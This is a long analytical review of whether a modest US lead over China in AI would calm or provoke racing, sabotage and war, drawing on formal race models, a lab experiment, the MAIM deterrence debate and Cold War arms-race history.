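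A state at level 1 whose rival is at level 2 can wait and learn to use the technology more safely, but the rival might win first. It gambles on its crude version only if hostility is high enough to make losing very bad and that version has a decent chance of working. Greater hostility can partly make up for a lower chance of success, and vice versa, but each has a minimum. If hostility is below its minimum, for example, the state waits however good its technology is.

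Closing the gap raises the danger if the laggard had been waiting, because both states now deploy a version they don't fully understand. It lowers the danger if the laggard had been gambling, because the laggard can now get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner in between may see that cheating is the only way to win.

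The main version of the model has only one size of gap before somebody masters the technology. An extension, in which no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, includes a large gap, a small gap and a tie. The large gap is the most dangerous of the three when hostility is high and the laggard's technology works well, but the safest when hostility is low or the laggard's technology works poorly.

So a laggard can behave worse when the lead is large than when it is small. But this result assumes that a laggard's chance of success, once it gets its turn, depends on its own technology and not on how far ahead the leader is. If an American system could defend against a Chinese one two years older, a larger lead would make the gamble less likely to work, and so less tempting.

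The model also assumes that research is free and moves at a fixed speed, so it can't show whether the laggard would work harder. Stafford and colleagues expect that if the laggard could give up, effort and corner-cutting would peak around the point where it was about to do so. They didn't model this, but if they are right, the worst lead is one just short of making the laggard give up. A policy of keeping the lead modest might hold it at about that size.

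In this model, lower enmity never increases the danger, but changing the size of the lead can raise or lower it, depending on facts about the laggard that the leader may not know.

#### The "Goldilocks" gap

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) comes closest to recommending a moderate gap. It examines when a leader could persuade a laggard to stay out of a race by sharing technology. The precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

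Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side cheats, the race resumes. In one of their numerical examples, the bargain works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries:

- With a gap of one, the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader.
- With a gap of two, both sides prefer the bargain to a race.
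- With a gap of three or more, the leader stops sharing, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

They call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when the stakes of reaching transformative AI are high, discoveries are frequent, each discovery is unlikely to be the transformative one, and ordinary advances in AI are moderately valuable.

This supports a modest lead much less than it seems to. Within that range, a laggard that has no bargain with the leader keeps researching however far behind it is, because ordinary AI advances are valuable in themselves. The moderate gap helps by giving the leader a reason to keep its promises. If the United States held its lead at the ideal size but kept restricting technology and offered China nothing in return, the model still predicts a race.

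When ordinary advances are worth little, the laggard gives up once it is far enough behind, which is known as the discouragement effect. China's situation seems closer to the case where ordinary advances are valuable, because a laggard still benefits from its own AI.

### When a leader can afford to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a simpler choice. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work, or to pause. Four quantities determine what they do:

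- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in things such as computing power and research. It affects each side's chance of winning.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both countries if the winner's AI escapes control. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be larger than that.
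- The uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it works like luck. When it is near 0, the slightest advantage decides the race.

In the model, the winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI if it raced and no chance if it paused. A country that pauses can still win, but it takes a handicap equivalent to 0.15 on the scale of the capability gap. Pausing in this model is therefore more like proceeding with full precautions, and it puts a confident leader at little disadvantage.

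If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). In one example, the winner takes everything (W = 1), losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

When the countries are level and both race, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15) from winning and −0.5 × 0.15 from losing, or about 0.28 in total. If it paused while its rival raced, its chance of winning would drop to 18 percent and its expected payoff to 0.06. If its rival paused, it would still get more by racing (0.57) than by pausing (0.50). Both countries therefore race, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

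If the leader instead has an advantage of 0.3, it wins 95 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice, and 82 percent of the time when it pauses and the laggard races. The leader's expected payoff is 0.79 from pausing and 0.66 from racing, so it pauses. The laggard's is 0.13 from racing and 0.05 from pausing, so it races. The chance of disaster falls from 15 percent to under 3 percent because the laggard, the only country racing, rarely wins.

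The leader races when the gap is below about 0.22 and pauses when it is larger. At that threshold, it would win about 90 percent of races between countries making the same choice.

#### The four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In *Preemption* both countries race, and in *Safe Harmony* both pause. In *Subversion* the leader pauses and the laggard races. In *Trust* each country pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise, so the outcome depends on diplomacy. The table applies their formulas to three gaps and three levels of harm from losing control, with W and σ as before.

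| Cost of lost control (C) | Level (Δ = 0) | Small lead (Δ = 0.1) | Large lead (Δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

At least if the aim is to avoid disaster, a small lead is never better than a large one here. In the middle row, it is also worse than no lead. Countries that are level could agree to pause, but with a small lead, the country behind would cheat on such an agreement and the country ahead isn't confident enough to pause alone.

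The formulas do produce something like the provocation argument, in that the further behind a country is, the more it must fear disaster before it will match a pause by the leader. The harm from losing control has to be at least 1.6 when the countries are level, 2.8 with the small lead and 3.9 with the large one. This is partly because racing nearly quadruples a distant laggard's chance of winning, from 5 to 18 percent, but less than doubles a level country's, from 50 to 82 percent. The laggard also worries less about the risk from its own racing, since that risk only matters if it wins.

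But this effect soon levels off, and the required cost never exceeds 4.2, however large the lead. An American lead that was already large could double without making China much less willing to pause.

Countries in the model can only race or pause, so the model can't be used to study how hard a laggard races. Racing also costs no money. Against a leader that pauses, the laggard gains 0.08 by racing when the gap is 0.3, but only 0.005, or half a percent of the value of winning safely, when the gap is 0.6. If racing required a national programme that cost more than that, a laggard so far behind would give up.

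The winner's advantage, W, also matters. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, countries that are level could both pause even when C is only 1. Like the results from models that include enmity, this suggests that a leader can calm a race by making defeat less bad for its rival.

### The argument that parity calms a race

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that parity is a reason to stop racing. They were replying to people who saw the success of DeepSeek's R1 model as a reason for America to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because each has a good chance of dying.

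They then consider a race without a finish line, where each further step ahead is worth more than the last. If a country's AI is 5 percent better than its rival's, the country might gain an extra 5 percent of world output. If it is 10 percent better, the gain might be 20 percent. The leader therefore has the most reason to push further ahead. When the countries are level, the next step is worth the least, and the rival can cancel it out by matching the investment.

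In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are less optimistic about evenly matched countries. In their RAND model, two identical countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below 50 percent, of being first.

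Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. If c is less than 16, both countries accelerate, and both bear c even though their odds remain even. If c is more than 16, both can keep to the normal pace, but only if each trusts the other to do so. Once one accelerates, the other bears c anyway and might as well accelerate too.

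In a version with many rounds, cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and countries benefit more from the normal pace until it does. A country then has more to lose by breaking an agreement. The agreement still works only if each country can check what the other is doing.

The two countries in this model are identical, so it can't show what a lead does, but a lead might matter. If a country were so far behind that accelerating would raise its chance of being first by only 5 percentage points, accelerating alone would be worth 4 instead of 16, and a much smaller risk would deter it. But it would still accelerate if the leader did.

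#### Where the disagreement comes from

The main disagreement is about what a small lead is worth. In the footrace and most of the formal models, one competitor wins outright, as in a patent race, so a small improvement matters most when the competitors are level. If the payoff instead grows gradually with the lead, and faster as the lead gets longer, a small improvement matters least when they are level.

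So far, the second picture seems closer to the truth. The United States has been months ahead of China for years without dominating it. But a government that expects AI to start improving itself rapidly might think a lead of a few months at the right time would be decisive, and it would then see a close race as the most urgent kind.

Goldstein and Salib also assume that the two countries can jointly cancel the race and that both dislike risk. They agree that without the option to cancel, evenly matched runners should "run like mad". In most of the formal models, countries can't sign a binding agreement, but the results are compatible with Goldstein and Salib's. In the Roussel table, evenly matched countries that fear disaster enough can both pause or both race, as they can in the RAND model when c is high. Parity makes a truce possible in these cases, but the countries still have to negotiate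 it.

The models also differ on who controls the risk. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends only on how careful the winner was, so a leader that expects to win can remove most of the danger by pausing. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full harm if either accelerates, so one country's pause achieves nothing unless the other pauses too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two countries that are already racing and must decide when to deploy. In the model, the loser gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally, whoever caused it. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect their decision, and even a frightening accident wouldn't slow the race.

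Whether a large lead would bring more caution depends heavily on this point. A large lead would be valuable if American companies far ahead of China could make AI much safer by taking their time, but worth much less if Chinese companies would create the same danger while America waited.

### An AI race played by people

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more money straight away. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied.

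The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose in proportion to the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players could see each other's moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People were about equally likely to play unsafe when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict how they played.

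The first failure also fits poorly with an earlier model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The model predicts that when supremacy is close and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, safe behaviour will take over only if the risk of a setback is above 78 percent, so the 60 and 90 percent groups should have behaved differently from each other.

The more interesting results come from analyses that the researchers planned only after seeing these failures. They examined 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onwards. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an opponent who had just made one. For a player who was level and had just played safe, this nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move. The effect was statistically significant in both full versions of the analysis (p = 0.001 and 0.002).

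Race position was a weaker predictor. When both players had just played safe, each step further ahead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter in one version, which was only just significant (p = 0.048). In the other version, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). But when a player's last move was unsafe and the opponent's was safe, the estimates imply that being further ahead made another unsafe move slightly more likely. The paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is therefore stronger than its evidence.

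The design makes it hard to separate a rival's lead from its behaviour. Everyone started level, and players could get ahead only by playing unsafe more often than their opponent. A player two steps behind faced someone who had made four more unsafe moves. Players who seemed to respond to being behind may have been responding to the risks they had watched their opponent take. To separate the two, an experiment would have to give some players a head start at random, as Kassab and Xie did in their patent race.

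Players also couldn't choose how much effort to make. They could accelerate only by taking risks, and those risks affected only the player who took them. The experiment therefore can't show whether a government that is far behind would spend more, or whether it would endanger other countries to catch up.

The players' behavior suggests that the provocation argument may misidentify what provokes rivals. If governments respond as these players did, Beijing would react more to seeing American companies drop their precautions than to a few extra months of American lead. Unlike governments, however, the players could see every move their rival made. A government that can't see whether its rival is being careful may take the rival's growing lead as a sign of carelessness.

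## Could a large lead provoke sabotage or attack?

A rival that can't win an AI race can instead hold the leader back, through sabotage or, at the extreme, war. A large American lead could therefore be dangerous even if it caused China to spend less on its own AI. The racing models mostly leave out sabotage and war.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes can't is the *commitment problem*. A country that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well later, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is stronger. The rival foresees this and may attack while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

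In a simple version with made-up numbers, a leader and a laggard are dividing something worth 100 this year and 1,000 over all later years. A war would settle the division for good and cost each side 50. The laggard has a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 percent chance later.

If the laggard fights now, it can expect half of 1,100, minus 50, which is 500. If it waits, the leader could give it all of this year's 100. After that, the leader would need to offer only as much as the laggard could expect from a later war, which is 20 percent of 1,000, minus 50, or 150. Waiting is worth at most 250, so the laggard attacks. Both sides would do better to split everything equally in peace, for 550 each, but the leader can't commit to that.

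| Laggard's chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most the laggard can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50 | 500 | 250 |
| 50% | 45% | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 20% | 20% | 50 | 170 | 250 |
| 50% | 20% | 500 | 50 | 100 |

The laggard in the third row settles because it is already weak and expects to stay equally weak. A large lead gives it no reason to attack if the lead is stable, but it would have a reason if it expected to become much weaker. If the decline is gradual, as in the second row, the leader can compensate the laggard as it weakens. Waiting is also more attractive when war would be very destructive, as in the fourth row.

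### How far AI would shift the balance of power

Fearon has since written a chapter on AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let one country conquer another that has nuclear weapons. On this view, the laggard's chances in the example wouldn't fall very far, and war would remain extremely destructive.

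To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed almost all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could be confident of success. The rival could also respond with decoys, hidden weapons and other ways of delivering its weapons. He points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, China could still protect its most important interests even if it were years behind in AI.

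This is a good reason for Beijing not to panic, but it helps only if Beijing believes it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what AGI can do. He cites Japan in 1941 as a country that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in AI.

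Nuclear weapons also deter sabotage less well than they deter war. A large attack on American data centres would carry an obvious risk of escalation. A cyberattack costs much less, and the attacker may hope that nobody can prove who did it. Most of the debate about preventive action in AI therefore concerns sabotage.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known account is a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether or not it kept control of the AI, because it could dominate them if it did and the AI might endanger everyone if it didn't. They conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and would disable a threatening project, covertly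 or openly.

Each country would then hesitate to bid for dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. They think this is already the default situation and want governments to make it more stable.

MAIM and the provocation argument share the premise that a larger lead looks more threatening. But MAIM predicts sabotage in response, and the fear of sabotage is supposed to keep both countries from trying to pull decisively ahead. Aiming for a modest lead is not part of the advice.

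#### Objections and replies

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the idea in a RAND commentary, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to act. Finally, a country that reached superintelligence quickly enough might be able to block the attack, which gives countries a reason to hurry.

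Their most serious objection is that MAIM could itself cause a war. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might misread them. Mazarr adds that mutual assured destruction worked because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither gained from striking first. MAIM, by contrast, depends on a readiness to strike first.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, that building superintelligence creates tension between countries whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They think the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. Their first point fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't resolve doubts about whether the threat is credible or whether countries can see a rival's progress.

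AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses how hard it is to see a rival's progress. That difficulty matters for a modest lead too, because American restraint would reassure China only if China could verify it.

#### When deterrence would hold

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives a personal probability for each. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

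1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI down. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States doesn't back down, which is the outcome most likely to end in war. The three probabilities are one analyst's judgements, and modest changes to each would change the result a lot. If all three were 80 percent, for example, the chance that MAIM slows AI down would be 51 percent.

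Deterrence also depends on how fast AI improves. If the United States pulled ahead in a sudden jump, China might not notice in time to respond. If progress were slow, China could keep up, and the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney expects a pace in between, over months to years, which would probably give China enough time.

China would probably have to limit its own AI as well, since the United States would likely retaliate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. Even then, each side would need a reliable way to check that the other wasn't secretly trying to pull ahead.

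#### Sabotage as an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Growth is highest if both cooperate. But each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so in a single round both choose sabotage.

Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. This is somewhat surprising for repeated rounds, which often make cooperation easier, as they did in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

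In the single-round game, the leader sabotages the laggard too. Two countries that are exactly level can also end up sabotaging each other because of a prisoner's dilemma, so Root's model gives little reason to think that a modest lead would prevent sabotage. Mueller likewise warns that a country that already had AGI might attack its rivals to preserve its advantage.

### What would trigger preventive action?

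A government that is far behind might sabotage or attack the leader because of the present gap, because it expects the gap to grow, or because it believes a decisive threshold is near. It could have all three motives at once, but each would call for a different policy.

Of the three, the present gap is the weakest reason to attack. A country can tolerate being behind for years if it doesn't expect its position to get much worse, as in the third row of the table. The gap still matters to a government that thinks the leader can already coerce it.

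In Fearon's theory, a state attacks because it expects a rival to grow stronger, and economists disagree about how much growth to expect. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate, so an early lead in AGI wears away, and another in which AGI lets the leader entrench its position permanently. A Chinese government that expected the lead to wear away could tolerate being two years behind, but it might fear being two months behind if it expected the lead to become permanent.

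A government that fears a rival will cross some threshold in AI could resort to sabotage or attack over a lead of almost any size. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten sabotage if America approached AI that could repeatedly improve itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly think a government would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI builds better AI in a rapid cycle. But they doubt that most policymakers take superintelligence seriously enough to start a war over it, at least before seeing concrete evidence.

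In RAND's exercises, participants advised on how the American government should respond to an AGI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response. This is only weak evidence that the belief matters, because giving advice in an exercise is much less risky than launching a real attack, and those participants may have been more hawkish to begin with.

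Delaney rejects the idea of a sharp threshold. If the United States reached superintelligence a week before China, that wouldn't by itself make America supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capability. But a government that believed in a threshold would have the same motive to act even if it was mistaken.

### Would a modest lead help if AI sped up its own development?

A modest lead keeps the present gap small, but it does less to limit how much the gap is expected to grow. Suppose, for illustration, that American AI begins to do most AI research and US progress becomes five times as fast. If China reaches the same point six months later, the United States will by then have made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace, or 10 months' worth if China is only two months behind.

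So a smaller lead does proportionally less damage to China's position. But to keep the gap to six months of progress at the old pace, the United States would have to enter this period only about five weeks ahead, and nobody can measure the lead that precisely. Even a five-week lead might be too large if AI kept accelerating after China reached the same point.

A modest lead also does little to ease the fear of a threshold, since the leader would still cross it first. It could even make sabotage more tempting. Suppose China could delay American AI by six months, the minimum delay that Delaney counts. That would put China two months ahead if the American lead were four months, but would leave it 18 months behind and facing retaliation if the lead were two years. Retaliation against China's own AI would deter it less if it were far behind, though, because it would have less to lose. Mueller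 compares such an exchange to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

The better argument for a modest lead is that a laggard close behind may want the leader to continue. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let America reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. Sabotage would then deprive China of the technology it hoped to copy. This argument depends more on whether China can keep learning from American models than on the length of the lead. If American labs prevented that, even a short lead might begin to look permanent.

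Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. The United States could limit its lead over China to three months and still be too far ahead for Russia to catch up.

### Reassurance and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also show restraint in using AI against other countries, watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

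The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no single advance would give one country complete dominance. In the example, this corresponds to the case where the laggard's chances decline slowly enough for the leader to compensate it. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the case for restraint would remain, but promises made beforehand would be much harder to keep.

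A second RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), puts more weight on withstanding disruption. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, and it doesn't aim to win the AI race or slow it. A rival has less reason to attempt an attack that would achieve little, however large the American lead.

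Reassuring rivals is harder. Mueller notes that they tend to focus on whatever confirms their suspicions, so slowing down may not change China's view of America much. He also advises the leader not to oversell AGI's military potential, although AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate it when they seek investment.

None of this removes the commitment problem, since a country with overwhelming power could abandon its earlier promises. As a partial remedy, Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI systems' basic rules that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without that rule. But China would have to trust that the rule was real and would last, and the United States might not want to limit its own options.

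## How did rivals respond to large leads in earlier arms races?

Governments have often fallen far behind a rival in weapons, and their responses are better evidence about states than the behaviour of companies or experimental subjects. The record is mixed. The Soviet Union mobilised after Hiroshima and built up its missiles after the United States exposed how few it had, and China has nearly tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020. But Germany stopped trying to catch up with the British navy, and for years after 1991 no country tried to match American military power.

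In several of these cases, the government that was behind had known about the gap for years before it acted. The gap alone can't explain why it suddenly mobilised, so it helps to look at what else changed at that time.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American lead was about four years. Soviet leaders had signs of Western progress for most of the war. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian says that a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the report was disinformation.

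Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, read the intelligence that autumn and reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*, Kurchatov clearly understood the Americans' progress. Yet Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project had only about 1,000 people in early 1945, and perhaps fewer. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

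On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that set up a Special Committee under Beria. The decree gave the committee its own staff and funding, and required it to propose within ten days which institutes and factories it should take over. No other organisation could interfere in the work or ask about it without special permission. The decree also moved the minister for munitions from that post to run the new atomic industry. In January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the country's west, but by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in the project, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

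This is as clear a case of mobilisation as any in history, but the size of the American lead doesn't explain why it happened when it did, because the Americans were about as far ahead in July 1945 as in August. The end of the war probably helped by freeing people and factories, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Germany had already surrendered when Kurchatov and Beria made their modest request in May.

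Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked. Holloway writes that Stalin also saw the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give America the upper hand in the postwar settlement. Stalin could have drawn the same conclusions if America had been only one year ahead. But a longer lead meant more years of American monopoly, which may have made building a Soviet bomb more urgent.

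General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, also tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that America controlled 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. The next year, the Soviet Union found large deposits in its occupation zone in Germany. This case therefore included all three things that tend to accompany a large lead, so it can't show how the Soviet Union would have responded to the lead alone.

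### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, followed less than four months later, on 31 January 1958. The Soviet lead in lifting power was larger. Explorer 1 weighed about 14 kilograms, while Sputnik 2, launched in November 1957, weighed about 500. A rocket that could lift that much could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. The United States was still ahead in bombers and nuclear weapons.

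Within a year, the American government had responded by creating NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and by passing a law that provided about $1 billion over four years for education, especially in science, mathematics and foreign languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million in a single year.

Sputnik supports the claim that falling behind provokes mobilisation, but it casts doubt on the idea that a modest lead would avoid this. The Soviet lead was four months, which is shorter than most estimates of today's American lead in AI. The satellite shocked Americans because anyone with a suitable radio could hear it, and because it came from a country they had thought backward. Domestic politics amplified the shock, since the Democrats could use it against President Eisenhower and each of the armed services wanted money for its own missiles.

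One of those Democrats, Kennedy (1958), warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* that America was approaching a dangerous "missile-lag period". This supposed Soviet advantage became known as the missile gap. According to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, Eisenhower's planners chose to rely on bombers for a few years and wait for better missiles rather than respond as fast as possible. They thought it would be wildly wasteful to build huge numbers of early missiles that would soon be obsolete. A government that feels threatened may therefore still put off spending if it expects the technology to improve quickly.

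The United States had been responding to a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, deputy secretary of defence under Kennedy, recalled in an interview with WGBH that within weeks of taking office in 1961 the new team concluded that the United States was ahead. Kennedy still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly as insurance against what the Soviet Union might build later.

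#### The race to the Moon

The space race also shows that a country that is behind can choose where to compete. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, 23 days before Alan Shepard made a short American flight into space. Later that April, the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba embarrassed President Kennedy, who then asked what contest in space America could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised that the Moon was a good choice because a landing needed a far bigger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet head start would count for little. NASA's budget rose from about $1 billion in 1961 to more than $5 billion in 1965.

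The Soviet Union was slower to respond when the roles reversed. It didn't formally commit to landing a person on the Moon until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy announced the American goal. After the Americans landed in 1969, it turned towards space stations, and in 1974 it halted work on its Moon rocket, which had failed in all four test launches. This looks more like the discouragement effect, since landing second would have brought little prestige and no extra safety.

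### The Soviet missile build-up

On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric told the world in a speech in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the missile gap favoured America. In the extracts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he counted 600 heavy bombers and "tens of thousands" of nuclear delivery vehicles among American forces. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike.

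The speech was meant as a signal. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, Gilpatric linked it to the dispute over access to Berlin and to discussions with NATO allies. A year after the speech, the Soviet Union had 20 operational intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the United States had 160, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

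The Soviet force then grew quickly. A later American *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the Office of the Historian, projected 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 in mid-1965. The Soviet Union passed the American total of 1,054 around 1970 and had about 1,500 by 1972.

Part of the Soviet build-up was already on the way before Gilpatric's speech, so the speech did not cause all of it. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), written a month before the speech, states that the Soviet Union had probably decided to build only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a smaller model. It projected that numbers would start rising significantly after that model arrived in late 1962, reaching 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963.

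Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted about missiles for years while knowing how few the Soviet Union had. The speech made public that the Americans now knew this too. The bluff no longer protected the Soviet Union, even though the gap in forces had not changed.

Before the largest part of the build-up, the United States also deployed hundreds of new missiles, the Soviet Union backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and Leonid Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev in 1964. Any of these events could have strengthened the case for more missiles. After the crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the Soviet Union would never let itself be caught like that again.

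American analysts did not predict the surge in Soviet missiles. CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) judged that the Soviet Union was not trying to match American missile numbers. Its reasons were that Soviet leaders couldn't easily afford such an effort and knew the United States would detect it and match or exceed it. This describes the discouragement effect without using the term, but within about six years the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

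#### The Cuban gamble

The size of the US lead in ICBMs probably mattered most in Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba. Weapons and Warfare traces the idea to a meeting in February 1962, where Khrushchev learned that the Soviet Union was still years away from having a sizeable force of reliable ICBMs. It already had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could reach much of the United States from Cuba. If it had been only slightly behind in ICBMs, putting missiles in Cuba would have added much less to its power.

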